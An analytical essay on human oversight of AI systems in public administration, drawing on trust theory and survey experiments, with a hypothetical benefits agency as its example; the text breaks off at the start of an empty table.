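# When Trust in Human Oversight of AI Is Justified

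## What is human oversight of AI, and who is asked to trust it?

Human oversight of AI means monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce the risks of its use. Overseers can be people or organizations, from a caseworker who reviews one output at a time to an outside auditor who goes through the logs afterwards. Governments and companies cite these overseers as a reason to accept AI in decisions about welfare, medicine, policing and hiring, promising that a person will correct the software's mistakes. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe or recommend human oversight in the public sector. Technology executives make the same promise, but *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (Axios, 2025) found it still unclear who these humans are and where they fit in.

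A benefits agency might buy an AI system that reads each application and recommends approval or refusal. A caseworker sees the recommendation and can open the file and override the system. The company that built the system is its developer, the agency is its deployer, and the claimants are the decision subjects, the people whom the decisions affect. The example also includes a manager who sets the caseworkers' workload, an analyst who watches the pattern of decisions, a compliance officer, an outside auditor, and an appeals body for claimants who contest a refusal. The agency is hypothetical, but *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) describes American agencies that use algorithmic systems to determine who qualifies for a benefit and how many hours of home care a person gets.

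### Monitoring and intervening

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful definition of human oversight so far, which came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. It defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people must monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law call for it.

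"Deliberate" means that somebody has assigned the role. A clerk who happens to notice an odd refusal is useful but is not an overseer. Monitoring without any power to intervene is not oversight either. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), gives the example of Ofqual, the British exams regulator, which used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Overseers also need information, because a stop button is of little use to someone who can't tell when to press it.

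Under this definition, oversight succeeds if it makes harms less likely and less severe. Gaube and colleagues describe three ways to do this, each harder than the last, and an agency that announces "human oversight" could mean any of them. In a *handover*, the human takes over where the system reaches its limits. At the benefits agency, for example, the system might flag a claim whose income records conflict with what the claimant declared and pass it to a caseworker. *Error detection* is harder because the caseworker must spot a wrong recommendation that looks like all the others. *Synergy* requires the caseworker to overturn wrong recommendations without also overturning right ones, ideally so that human and system together decide better than either would alone.

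People also disagree about how much the term "human oversight" covers. Green uses it narrowly, for human judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a specific prediction or decision. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban prefer a much wider sense that covers the whole life of a system, including the choice of whether to use AI at all, and gives benefit recipients a say. Green's criticism is aimed at oversight in the narrow sense, and the remedy he proposes (agencies must justify an algorithm in writing and win public approval before using it) would itself count as oversight under the wide definition. Gaube and colleagues take a position between the two, in which oversight extends well beyond the single decision but is tied to a system in use.

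### Two layers and three levels

Their architecture has two layers. The task layer consists of the AI system, the job it does or assists with, any people who use it, and the organisation around them. The oversight layer has matching parts, which are the task of reducing risk, the overseers, any tools that support them, and the organisation that gives them time, authority and someone to report to. Overseers gather information from the task layer, assess it against the goals of oversight, and decide whether to intervene. They then watch what happens and repeat the process.

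The layers contain roles, and one person can hold several. A benefits caseworker works in the task layer when using a recommendation to settle a claim, and in the oversight layer when asking whether the recommendation is sound. The caseworker therefore has to question the recommendations while also getting through the day's claims.

Gaube and colleagues argue that the oversight layer usually needs at least three levels:

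- *Real-time oversight* deals with single outputs, and can halt, change or override them before they do harm.
- *Systemic oversight* looks for faults in how the system performs and answers with retraining, redesign or a change in the way people work. It often relies on data from many cases.
- *Compliance oversight* enforces legal and contractual obligations.

Their hiring example shows why oversight at one level is not enough. An AI system transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's fit. Poor audio causes transcription errors, which are worse for applicants whose first language is not English. A hiring manager who notices a garbled transcript can ignore that score and judge the applicant independently. But the manager sees one applicant at a time, so a technician with figures for whole groups is needed to notice that scores are slipping for non-native speakers in general.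 A compliance officer is needed to judge whether the decline amounts to unfair treatment and to stop the system if it does.

### First-degree and second-degree oversight

In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) classifies overseers differently, by whether they could have changed the initial decision. He calls this ability *counterfactual influence*. Overseers who have it exercise first-degree oversight, while those without it exercise second-degree oversight and can only correct a decision after it has been made. Meta, which owns Facebook, uses both in content moderation. Human moderators who decide whether a flagged post stays up exercise first-degree oversight. The company's Oversight Board exercises second-degree oversight by hearing appeals, and in 2022 it restored a post that the partly automated system had removed.

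If a caseworker overrides a wrong refusal of benefits, the claimant may never learn that there was a problem. But the money stops if the caseworker misses the error, and the correction then has to come from an audit or an appeal. Green points out that a right to human review after the fact puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or the knowledge to use that right.

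The test of counterfactual influence has the awkward consequence that some development work looks like first-degree oversight. Suppose a bank's software blocks card payments that look fraudulent. During development, someone had to decide how probable fraud must be before the software blocks a payment. A higher threshold would mean fewer blocked payments. Once the system runs by itself, nobody judges individual payments, but that earlier decision shapes every outcome. Laux wants to decide case by case which development work counts as first-degree oversight. He includes some of it because the deployer of a fully automated system might contribute nothing except the ability to switch the system off.

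Counterfactual influence alone is probably too broad a criterion. The legislators who set the income limit for a benefit also influence every decision about it, but nobody would call them overseers of the AI. The definition from Gaube and colleagues offers a plausible way to narrow it. A developer who picks a refusal threshold only to speed up processing influences claims but doesn't oversee anything. A developer fits both accounts if their assigned job is to limit wrongful refusals and they set the threshold for that purpose, check the results and adjust it.

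The degree of oversight also depends on which decision one has in mind. The agency's analyst cannot change last month's refusals except by having them reopened, but a new threshold changes next month's recommendations. With that caveat, the roles at the benefits agency line up roughly like this:

| Role | Level | What the overseer can do | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Real-time | Override a recommendation before the agency decides the claim | First |
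| Analyst | Systemic | Spot faults across many claims and ask for retraining or a new threshold | Second for past claims, first for future ones |
| Compliance officer | Compliance | Order changes or suspend the system when it breaches a rule | Second for past claims, first for future ones |
| Outside auditor | Systemic or compliance | Examine records and report failures | Second |
| Appeals body | Outside the three levels, strictly speaking | Reverse a refusal that a claimant contests | Second |
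| Developer | Before use begins | Set the threshold for recommending refusal | First, in some cases |

### Who trusts, and what they trust

To trust someone is to be willing to depend on them while knowing that they may let you down. The phrase "trust in human oversight" does not specify who is trusting or what they trust. The trust may come from a claimant, the agency, a regulator or a member of the public. It may be placed in one overseer, the organisation that employs the overseer, or the whole arrangement of caseworkers, analysts, auditors and appeals.

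Trust may be justified in one of these objects but not in another. A conscientious caseworker may work for an agency that allows no time to open the file. Good individuals also do not guarantee a good arrangement. When Gaube and colleagues documented the roles in their hiring example, they found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between two formally designated overseers, which is not a fault in either person.

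Claimants have the most at stake and the least choice about relying on the agency, and most will never meet the caseworker. They rely on oversight to catch mistakes in their own case, to take account of circumstances the form has no box for, and to give them a way to challenge a wrong decision. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a survey experiment on tax, welfare and bail decisions, treated several such concerns as separate conditions: whether people can assess an AI decision, whether government comes to depend on the system, and whether people can contest the outcome. A caseworker can help with the first, but the other two depend on the agency and the appeals body. Claimants therefore have to trust the whole arrangement, even if they start by trusting the caseworker.

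The agency, as deployer, relies on its caseworkers for two things. LOTI's *Humans in the Loop*, a piece from the London councils' innovation office, sets out the usual theory that caseworkers guard against AI error and that their presence keeps the system from counting as fully automated. Fully automated systems can face legal restrictions. Only the first function requires caseworkers to be good at their job. Regulators seldom deal with individual caseworkers. They rely on the agency as an organisation to control the risks that remain after technical safeguards, which is the role the EU's AI Act gives to oversight of high-risk systems.

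The public relies on oversight for a more general assurance that the state is treating people properly. The public is easier to survey than claimants, but a poll showing that citizens are comfortable with the agency's system would be weak evidence of what claimants think of it. *Automatically disadvantaged?* (Max Planck Society, 2025) reports surveys of more than 3,200 people in the US and the UK about AI in benefit decisions. Benefit recipients were more sceptical than other people, who overestimated how much recipients trusted AI even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses.

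### Three reasons for having oversight

Laux finds three rationales for oversight in law and scholarship. The first is safety and accuracy, with humans supposed to catch errors and keep the system from doing damage. The second is a set of values such as dignity, accountability, legitimacy and human autonomy. Even an accurate refusal may wrong a claimant if no person considered the case or will answer for it. The third is public trust, which regulators treat as a goal in its own right because people who trust a technology are more likely to use it and so bring about the benefits its supporters expect.

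*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) divides the reasons more finely, into nine roles. Several, such as the corrective, dignitary and accountability roles, belong under safety or values. Others fit neither very well, such as the "friction" role, which slows decisions down, and the "warm body" role, which keeps people in work. The list is useful for checking vague promises, because an overseer hired for one role may be useless in another.

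Safety and values depend on what overseers do, but trust depends on what other people believe about them, so oversight can achieve the third aim while failing at the first two. If the agency's caseworkers confirm every recommendation without opening a file, the agency can still say that a person signs off each claim, and claimants who hear this may trust the system more. But the same wrong refusals go out as would have without the caseworkers, and nobody has weighed the claimants' circumstances. If a scandal follows, the name on the refusal belongs to a caseworker who had no part in choosing or tuning the system.

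People may trust an AI system more when they are told that a human is involved in its decisions. Laux cites an online experiment by the public administration scholar Naomi Aoki that found this effect on initial trust. In an experiment with 2,143 people in the UK on systems for visas and parking permits, human involvement raised acceptance, but cost and accuracy mattered more, according to the University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens' acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness*. Support for AI with human oversight may be declining. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compared survey waves from before and after the boom. The share of answers favouring an AI decision with human oversight fell from 30% to 26%, while the share favouring a decision by humans alone rose from 18% to about 26%.

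Agencies have reason to make the assurance anyway. The Austrian Public Employment Service uses an algorithm to inform what help job seekers receive. According to Green, the agency praised the algorithm for its objectivity and precision, but when the public objected, called it a mere "second opinion" that a human must review. That description may calm critics whether or not the review changes anything. The EDPS warns that deployers, like the people affected, can wrongly assume that human operators will inevitably find and fix whatever goes wrong.

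Empty oversight can keep people's trust for a long time because its failures do not always come out. Some do, as when Michigan's faulty system for detecting unemployment fraud led to $75 million of liability for the state. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, who note this case, also observe that when automated benefit systems fail, the causes are harder to find and the decisions harder to contest than when people misapply the rules by hand. Exposure may take years, and claimants bear the losses in the meantime.

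## When is trust in an overseer justified, and does a human presence justify it?

A claimant who hears that a caseworker checks every refusal may trust the benefits agency more, but whether the claimant should depends on the caseworker. Trust is an attitude of the person who depends on someone else, while trustworthiness is a quality of the person they depend on, and either can exist without the other. *Whom Can We Trust?*, a volume from the Russell Sage Foundation's research project on trust, describes the shift of attention from trust to trustworthiness as one of the project's main contributions. More trust is therefore not always better. Trusting people who haven't earned it does no good, and in many dealings people do better with some distrust.

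### Trust, reliance and confidence

Philosophers usually separate trust from reliance. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) explain in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* that relying on someone means predicting their behaviour from their record, without any view of their motives. Trusting someone also means expecting something of their motives or commitments, which is why a person who trusts can feel betrayed and not just surprised. An office manager relies on a caseworker to close thirty files a day, while a claimant who trusts the same caseworker expects them to care whether those thirty decisions are right. Some reliance is also forced, because claimants depend on the agency's overseers even if they think badly of them.

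Most claimants know nothing about the motives of the people who check their files. For such cases, Manzini and colleagues describe a third attitude, *confidence*, which rests on the norms around an institution, such as professional certification and law, rather than on beliefs about the people inside it. They discuss an argument that confidence is better than trust when the other side may have competing interests, because guarantees reduce the need to trust. In human oversight, though, the two are hard to separate. A guarantee that a qualified person reviews each refusal helps only if that person does the job well, so somebody still has to judge their competence and motives.

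### Competence and motive

In *The Logic and Limits of Trust* (1983), the sociologist Bernard Barber distinguished two things that people expect of professionals and office-holders. They expect technical competence in the role, and they expect fiduciary obligation, a duty in some situations to put other people's interests before one's own. A caseworker can fail on either count. They might not notice that the software misread an income record, or they might notice and let the refusal through because reopening the file would make the day's figures look worse.

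Competence is specific to a task. A caseworker may be excellent at assessing claims but poor at noticing when software has assessed one wrongly, and only measurement can show how well overseers catch such errors.

In their 1995 model of trust in organisations, the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman divided motive into benevolence and integrity, and listed ability as a third component. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) summarises ability as the skills that make someone effective in a given domain, benevolence as goodwill towards the truster, and integrity as adherence to principles the truster finds acceptable. The model separates these perceived qualities from trust itself, which also depends on the truster's temperament and the risk, so two claimants with the same opinion of a caseworker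 can differ in how willing they are to leave a refusal unchallenged.

In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), the political theorist Russell Hardin argues that we trust people when we believe they have an interest in taking our interests seriously, usually because they want the relationship to continue. He calls this *encapsulated interest*. It doesn't require kindness, since a shopkeeper who wants customers to come back has reason enough not to cheat them.

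Barber and Hardin agree that competence matters but disagree about what counts as a good motive. Suppose a caseworker will never deal with the claimant again and is paid the same whether or not refusals are right. On Barber's account, the claimant can still trust the caseworker if they take the duties of the office seriously. Hardin's account gives the claimant little reason for trust unless something else ties the caseworker's interests to the claimant's, such as an inspection that would expose a careless review. Hardin concluded that citizens are seldom in a position to trust a government in this sense. An agency that agreed with Barber would focus on selection and professional training, while one that agreed with Hardin would look at what happens to caseworkers who make mistakes.

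Another difficulty is that benevolence and integrity, both part of Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's model, can conflict. A caseworker who bends the income rule for a sympathetic claimant shows benevolence to that claimant but a lack of integrity to the next one. Integrity is probably the safer quality to want in someone who oversees decisions about thousands of people.

### Reasons that would change

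Trust in an overseer is justified when the overseer is trustworthy and the person trusts for reasons that would change if the overseer were untrustworthy. Suppose a claimant trusts an excellent caseworker because the agency wrote that a member of staff had reviewed the claim. The agency would have sent the same letter if staff had approved the day's refusals without opening a file, so the claimant has trusted the right person only by luck.

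Manzini and colleagues set a less demanding standard. They distinguish trust that the available evidence supports from trust in someone who really is trustworthy. They think real trustworthiness is what ultimately matters, but because people have only their evidence to go on, the paper mainly uses the evidential sense. On this view, good evidence makes trust reasonable but not compulsory. A claimant who reads a forged audit report and cannot detect the forgery is therefore justified in trusting the agency. This seems right about the claimant, who did nothing wrong, but it is little help in judging the agency.

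Manzini and colleagues therefore emphasise where the evidence comes from. In their view, users of AI assistants trust the developer as well as the assistant, and need to know about both competence and *alignment*, meaning whether the other side's interests and values fit their own. Evidence should come from the assistant's design, the practices of the organisation behind it, and third-party governance. The same reasoning applies to the benefits agency, where a claimant needs grounds for trusting both the caseworker and the employer who sets the caseworker's targets.

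Ferrario and Loi, in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (2022), set a stricter condition. The belief that a system is trustworthy must be justified, and the trust must also be *warranted*, a term they take from Alon Jacovi and colleagues. Trust is warranted when the system's actual trustworthiness causes it. Trust based on the forged audit fails this test even if the overseer is excellent, because the forger would have written the same report about a bad one. Ferrario and Loi add that a causal link does not determine how much trust is appropriate. Someone may have a sound reason to trust an overseer a little and still trust them far too much.

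On their account, trust means relying on something with little or no monitoring, yet an overseer's job is to monitor. They resolve this tension by changing what the public trusts. Patients trust the pair made up of a medical AI and the doctor who uses it, rather than the AI alone, and they can do so only if the doctor does not trust the AI completely. Similarly, a claimant can stop checking an agency's calculations because a caseworker still checks them. If the caseworker stops, the claimant no longer has a basis for trust but cannot see that anything has changed.

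A claimant can test each reason for trusting an overseer by asking whether it would still be there if the overseer did the job badly. A job title fails this test because a bad overseer would have one too. A good result from an independent spot check passes, because a bad overseer would have produced a bad result. The claimant's own experience of a caseworker catching a mistake also passes, though a single case is weak evidence.

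Trust and trustworthiness can combine in four ways:

| | The overseer is trustworthy | The overseer is not trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| **The claimant trusts** | The claimant can leave the checking to someone who does it well | Wrong refusals go out and the claimant does not appeal |
| **The claimant distrusts** | The claimant appeals needlessly, or never applies | The claimant keeps records, takes advice and appeals |

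Misplaced distrust is harmful. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, point out that people without confidence in a procedure may not use the service or abide by its decisions. Well-placed distrust can help people, but only if they can act on it. For example, it does not help a claimant who rightly distrusts the overseer but cannot afford an adviser.

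A reassuring leaflet moves people from distrust to trust whether their overseer is good or bad. This helps claimants with a good overseer but harms those with a bad one, which is the problem with making public trust a goal in itself. Improving overseers, or the evidence about them, avoids this problem.

### How likely must good oversight be?

The sociologist James Coleman, in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990), treated placing trust as a bet. Let p be the chance that the other party honours the trust, G what the truster gains if so, and L what the truster loses if not. The expected gain is p × G and the expected loss is (1 − p) × L. Trust pays when the gain is larger, which rearranges to

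p/(1 − p) > L/G

Suppose the agency has refused a claim after a caseworker's review. The claimant can accept the refusal or pay £50 to an adviser who will find any mistake. If the refusal is right, accepting it saves £50, so G is 50. If it is wrong, accepting it costs the claimant £450 after subtracting the saved fee, so L is 450. Because L is nine times G, p must exceed 0.9. Accepting gains the claimant £25 on average if p is 0.95 and loses £25 if p is 0.85.

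The formula can also be used to measure the caseworker's contribution. Suppose the AI recommends 100 refusals and 15 of them are wrong. With no check, p is 0.85 and the claimant should pay the adviser. A caseworker who catches nine of the errors and leaves the correct refusals alone sends out 91 refusals, of which 85 are right. That raises p to about 0.93, enough for the claimant to accept. A caseworker who catches only three errors sends out 97 refusals, so p is about 0.88 and the claimant should still pay for advice, even though a human is in the loop.

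Coleman's condition assumes that the person who decides whether to trust also wins or loses by the decision, which is often false in public administration. Suppose using the AI's recommendations saves the agency £40 a case in staff time, and a wrong refusal costs it £60 on average in complaints. The agency is then £40 better off when a refusal is right and £20 worse off when it is wrong. For the agency, L is half of G, so p need only exceed one third. The agency can sensibly trust an arrangement that no claimant should, because it collects the gain while claimants bear most of the loss.

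The formula has other limitations. It assumes that claimants can choose whether to use the adviser, but some cannot afford to. It uses a single p for everyone, although an arrangement that is right in 95% of cases overall may do much worse for people with irregular incomes or poor English. L has to include the consequences of a loss, because a claimant who misses a month's rent can lose far more than that sum. And p mixes competence with motive, so a careless overseer and a corrupt one get the same p if they let through equally many errors. In that respect the formula describes reliance better than trust. Its most serious limitation in practice is that claimants don't know p and have to estimate it, often knowing little more than that a human was involved.

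### What the mention of a human does

In 2021, Naomi Aoki found that people's initial trust in a system rose when they heard that a human was in the loop. They had no experience of the system yet, so they were responding to an assurance, not to anything an overseer had done.

The UK permit experiment by Horvath and colleagues gives a better idea of how large the effects are. In December 2019, respondents compared pairs of imaginary systems for issuing permits and chose the one they preferred, five times per task. Each system's features were randomly assigned, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature shifted the choice. Everyone judged systems for work visas, then for parking permits. The parking rules gave officials little discretion for half the respondents and a lot for the other half. The effects below are percentage-point changes in the chance that respondents chose a system.

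| Change in the system | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, wide discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm right in 99% of decisions, not 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Cost of £100, not £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| No right of appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| Human makes 25% of the decision, not 0% | +1 | +1 | +4 |
| Human makes 75% of the decision, not 0% | +4 | +3 | +1 |

Of the effects of human involvement in the table, only the four-point effect for visas is statistically significant at the 5% level. The right of appeal had at least twice as large an effect as human involvement in every task. Human involvement also did little to make up for a system's other faults, contrary to what the researchers had expected. Respondents disliked an inaccurate algorithm about as much with a human alongside it as without. These comparisons depend on the levels the researchers chose, and a smaller gap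 in accuracy would have produced a smaller effect. The table format also gave respondents more information than a real applicant would have.

Even at the lowest level of human involvement, the description said that an administrator processed the application while the algorithm made 100% of the decision. Respondents were therefore comparing an administrator with no say in the decision to one who made some of it. The experiment did not test the effect of merely mentioning a person, and how much the person decided, which respondents could see, changed few of their choices.

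Merely mentioning a human had a much larger effect in a German savings bank. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) recruited customers at two branches and analyzed data from 130 of them. For each of ten personal loans, customers had €100 to invest or keep, and they decided once alone and once after advice. They were randomly assigned to three equal groups. One received advice from an AI, another from a banker who had worked with the AI and had the final say, and the third received the banker's AI-assisted advice with no mention of the AI. Customers who knew that a banker was involved followed the advice 15.5 percentage points more often than the AI-only group. Yet the banker had not improved the advice, since seven of the ten recommendations turned out to be right with or without the banker.

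Because the two sets of advice differed on some loans, the researchers ran an online version in which everyone saw identical advice and was told it was right about 70% of the time. Among the 87 participants in the analysis, mentioning a banker still raised agreement with the advice by about 7 points. On average, participants guessed that bankers were right less than 70% of the time. The effect seemed to come from what the researchers call emotional trust, a feeling of comfort with the adviser, and it appeared mainly among people who were unsure of their own decisions. The evidence that belief in competence played no part is weaker, because answers to the questions meant to measure that belief were not very consistent with one another.

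Customers in the bank benefited from the extra trust because the advice was better than their own judgment. Payoffs in the banker group were about 45% higher than in the AI-only group. But customers' reasons for trusting the advice would apparently have been the same if it had been bad, and Yang and colleagues warn that the same effect could mislead people where AI predictions are unreliable.

Another pair of investment experiments provides contrary evidence. In the first study of *Human in the Loop, or Perceived Oversight?* (2026), published in *Psychology and Marketing*, participants read the same research report under one of four labels: a human, a black-box AI, an AI under human supervision, or a "glass-box" AI. The labels had small effects on credibility and none on investment behaviour. Participants found the report least credible when it was attributed to an AI under human supervision.

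Differences in setting might explain the conflict, though neither paper tested this. The bank's customers were in their own branch and knew that a banker had the final say. The term "human-supervised" does not specify what the supervisor did, and it may even suggest that the AI needs supervising. Mentioning a human does not raise trust reliably enough for an agency to count on it, let alone for a regulator to treat it as proof of anything.

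### Apparent and actual involvement

*Strange Loops* (2019), by Kiel Brennan-Marquez, Karen Levy and Daniel Susser, distinguishes between whether a human is actually involved in an automated decision and whether one appears to be. Sometimes a system that looks fully automated depends on hidden workers. The reverse case, in which a decision seems to have passed through human judgment but has not, matters more for oversight. The paper compares this case to a *skeuomorph*, a design feature that imitates an older object without its function. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, gives the example of the picture of a credit card that a phone displays when someone pays with it.

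People rely on human overseers and infer a good deal from their presence. Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 21 people who let out holiday homes about an Amsterdam proposal to use AI to find illegal rentals. Eight saw civil servants as able to correct the AI's errors, and thirteen judged whether the decision-maker meant well by whether it was a person, a machine or both. The researchers then showed 223 people a scenario in which a municipality used either a fully automated system or a combination of human and AI. Participants rated the combination higher on ability and benevolence and, in an exploratory analysis, on integrity. Those who perceived more ability and integrity also tended to see the process as fairer. Participants attributed these qualities to an official they knew almost nothing about. The result is not secure, because two earlier studies that Yurrita and colleagues describe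 found no difference in perceived fairness when a human supervised the AI.

Any of these inferences can be false. In-Mind describes a hypothetical hospital where doctors review treatment plans from an AI tool. Patients may assume that the doctor makes the plans more accurate, can explain them, and can change them. But the doctor may approve plans without improving them, may understand them no better than the patient does, and may have no authority to change them. In each of these cases, patients would trust the hospital more without having better reason to.

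A human presence is weak evidence that an overseer can be trusted, because it is so easy to claim. A sign of trustworthiness is informative when untrustworthy parties find it hard to copy. *Whom Can We Trust?* gives the example of newly arrived immigrants, who are often cheated by someone they trusted for coming from the same country. The shared background had been a fair guide until somebody found it profitable to exploit. Any agency can put a caseworker's name on a refusal, and an agency whose caseworkers never open a file has the most to gain from doing so.

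### Does better oversight earn more trust?

A few studies vary, or at least ask about, the quality of oversight as well as its presence. The second experiment in *Human in the Loop, or Perceived Oversight?* compared five signals that might explain why the apparent source of a report affects its credibility. The strongest was perceived adequacy of oversight, the inference that someone competent had reviewed the work before the reader saw it. This is encouraging because it suggests that people care whether a review was any good, but the finding is about perception, and a reader can infer a competent review where none took place.

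*Artificial Intelligence in Government*, the UK survey experiment on tax, welfare and bail decisions, varied how it described the arrangement itself. When the text presented AI as an efficient tool, trust in government rose, although respondents felt that citizens had less control. When it emphasized that people could not assess the AI's decisions, could not go back to working without it, or could not contest the outcome, trust and perceived control both fell sharply. Any overseer would need these abilities to do the job, so respondents were right to react this way on learning that these were missing.

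*Balancing Automation and Discretion* tested the effect of human involvement in decisions at a mock self-service kiosk, where participants renewed an identity document and applied for social housing. The AI decided alone, decided under human supervision, or advised a human who decided. The measurements showed no significant effects, but 43 participants across three arrangements are too few for that to mean much. In interviews, participants said they valued human involvement but wanted it to be meaningful, not symbolic. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, varied who had to answer for a public-sector AI system and who held them to account. Citizens saw humans as more legitimate than AI systems in the role of holding others to account. People may therefore want a human overseer for reasons unrelated to how many errors the human catches,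 and a survey that measures only trust will not separate those reasons from a belief that the human is competent.

The experiments suggest that trust depends more on what people hear about oversight than on the oversight itself. A bare mention of a human raised trust in Aoki's experiment and in the bank study, but was associated with the lowest credibility in the investment-report study. Specific information about accuracy, appeals or the means to contest a decision had larger and more consistent effects. None of these experiments tested whether people could tell a good overseer from a bad one when both were described the same way, and it is hard to see how they could have. The bank study came closest to the opposite test, in which the description changes but the quality does not. The advice was equally accurate, and trust still rose when a human was mentioned. A claimant's trust can follow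 the quality of oversight only if the claimant would also hear about bad oversight, and the agency that employs the overseers has little reason to report it.

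## Why would distrust built into an institution make it worth trusting?

When the benefits agency refuses a claim, the claimant does not know which caseworker reviewed the AI's recommendation or how long the review took. Knowing would not help much, because few claimants could tell a careful review from a careless one even if they watched it. Most of what they hear about the caseworkers comes from the agency itself. Their trust can therefore be justified only by how the institution works, regardless of which caseworker reviews the claim.

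Several sociologists and political theorists have argued that an institution deserves more trust when its rules assume that its people may be incompetent or dishonest. Such rules and checks are called *institutionalised distrust*. For example, if an auditor re-examines a random sample of every caseworker's files, nobody has to suspect any particular caseworker, and claimants can more safely rely on them all.

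### Depending without a choice

In *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, the sociologist Niklas Luhmann (2000) distinguishes two attitudes that people often confuse. People have *confidence* when they expect things to go well without considering an alternative, as when they take a Sunday walk without wondering whether a car will leave the road and hit them. People *trust* when they could have done otherwise and know that their choice may turn out badly, as when they leave a new babysitter alone in their home.

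The difference shows after a disappointment. The walker blames the driver, while the parent also regrets having hired the babysitter. Luhmann matches the two attitudes with two kinds of harm: a *danger* comes from outside, whatever one does, and a *risk* follows from one's own decision. The probability of the harm has no bearing on which kind it is. (This is not the confidence that Manzini and colleagues describe, because for Luhmann what counts is that the person has no alternative in view.)

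Luhmann adds that trust arises only where the possible damage may be greater than the advantage. Otherwise, deciding to go ahead is ordinary calculation. In the earlier example, a claimant who accepted a refusal saved the adviser's fee but risked losing far more, so accepting it would take trust. The agency stood to gain more from a right refusal than it lost on a wrong one, so by Luhmann's test it did not need trust.

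Most claimants never chose to depend on the agency. They need the money, only one agency pays it, and that agency has decided to use AI. Luhmann thinks this is normal in modern life, since nobody can opt out of the economy or the state. He sees no rational basis for accepting what one cannot avoid, and thinks people who lack confidence in the system can only feel unhappy and complain. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) apply his distinction between risk and danger to AI. An organisation that deploys a system takes a risk, but the people its decisions affect face a danger. They conclude that, in Luhmann's terms, it is meaningless to expect those people to trust the AI.

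That seems too strong for the benefits agency, because the boundary between danger and risk can move. Luhmann observes that elections turn some political confidence into trust, which becomes mere confidence again when people come to believe that voting changes nothing. Paaßen and colleagues retell another of his examples, in which rain was a danger until umbrellas existed and leaving home without one became a risk.

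A right of appeal does something similar for claimants. Because they could appeal, accepting a refusal becomes a decision, so it can be an act of trust. But the right also shifts blame onto claimants who don't appeal. A wrong refusal starts to look like their own mistake, even when they could not afford to appeal. If few people can use the appeal, it turns a danger into a risk only formally, because most claimants still have no choice but to accept the refusal.

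Unlike a person who lends money to a friend, claimants have not chosen the risk they face, so the agency cannot point to their consent to avoid answering for their losses. In *The Justification of Trust in Conflict*, the philosopher Rainer Forst (2022) ties the justification of trust to "relations of justification" between those who trust and those they trust. On that view, the agency must give claimants reasons that they can question, and someone must answer their questions. An average accuracy rate would not be enough, since the system may be much less accurate for claimants like them. Claimants also need grounds to think that someone will find errors in their files even if they don't find them first.

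### Meeting the system at the counter

The British sociologist Anthony Giddens described the same kind of dependence in *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990). He wrote about *abstract systems*, such as money or air travel, which most people rely on every day without understanding them. People meet such a system at its *access points*, where they deal with somebody who represents it. Giddens thought that passengers draw as much reassurance from a calm and cheerful cabin crew as from statistics about air safety. But the plane stays in the air mostly because of the work of people the passengers never see.

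At the benefits agency, the access points are the counter, the telephone line and the refusal letter. The caseworker who reviews the AI's recommendations may never speak to a claimant, so claimants can judge oversight by the manners of a telephone adviser who takes no part in it. People can also be treated well at an access point and still think poorly of the institution. Luhmann notes that people who think badly of bureaucracy in general often report that their own doctor or bank looks after them well.

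An access point can provide better evidence of a review than an adviser's politeness. If the adviser can tell the claimant which documents the reviewer compared, and can get the file reopened, the claimant has information that would be different if nobody had done the review.

Nobody could check every system they depend on in this way. In *Democracy and Trust*, the political theorist Mark Warren argues that the realistic alternative to trust is a general distrust that offers some security but impoverishes people's lives. Warranted trust frees people to spend their limited time on the institutions they have good reason to distrust.

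Some theorists, including Hardin, doubt that an institution is something people can trust. Warren discusses Hardin's view alongside that of the German political scientist Claus Offe. For Offe, trusting an institution means knowing the norms that define it and knowing that the people inside regard those norms as binding. That knowledge helps someone decide how far to trust a stranger who works there. Offe's account is plausible, but claimants still need some sign that caseworkers treat the rules as binding.

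### Sztompka's theory of trust

The Polish sociologist Piotr Sztompka thinks that democracies supply such signs. He treats trust as a bet on what other people will do, and distrust as a negative bet, in which the person expects harm and takes precautions. *Trust, distrust and the paradox of democracy* (Sztompka, 1997) argues that how much people trust an institution depends on three factors.

The first factor is *reflected trustworthiness*, the truster's own estimate of the other party. According to *Доверие* (Фреик, 2002), a Russian summary of Sztompka's 1999 book on trust, people base this estimate on the other party's reputation, present performance and appearance, all of which can mislead, and on the surroundings, above all whether anyone can hold the other party to account. The second factor is *basic trustfulness*, a readiness to trust that people acquire while growing up. The third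 is a *culture of trust*, a set of shared rules, based on a society's past experience, that encourage trust if it has usually been rewarded and suspicion if people have often suffered for trusting.

Only the first factor concerns a particular caseworker. A claimant with a trusting temperament, in a country with a strong culture of trust, might believe the same refusal letter whether or not anyone had opened the file. Sztompka still concentrates on the culture of trust, because he thinks political measures can change it more easily than the other two factors. He names five social conditions that help it grow, each with an opposite that encourages distrust. The right-hand column applies them to the agency.

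| Condition | Its opposite | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
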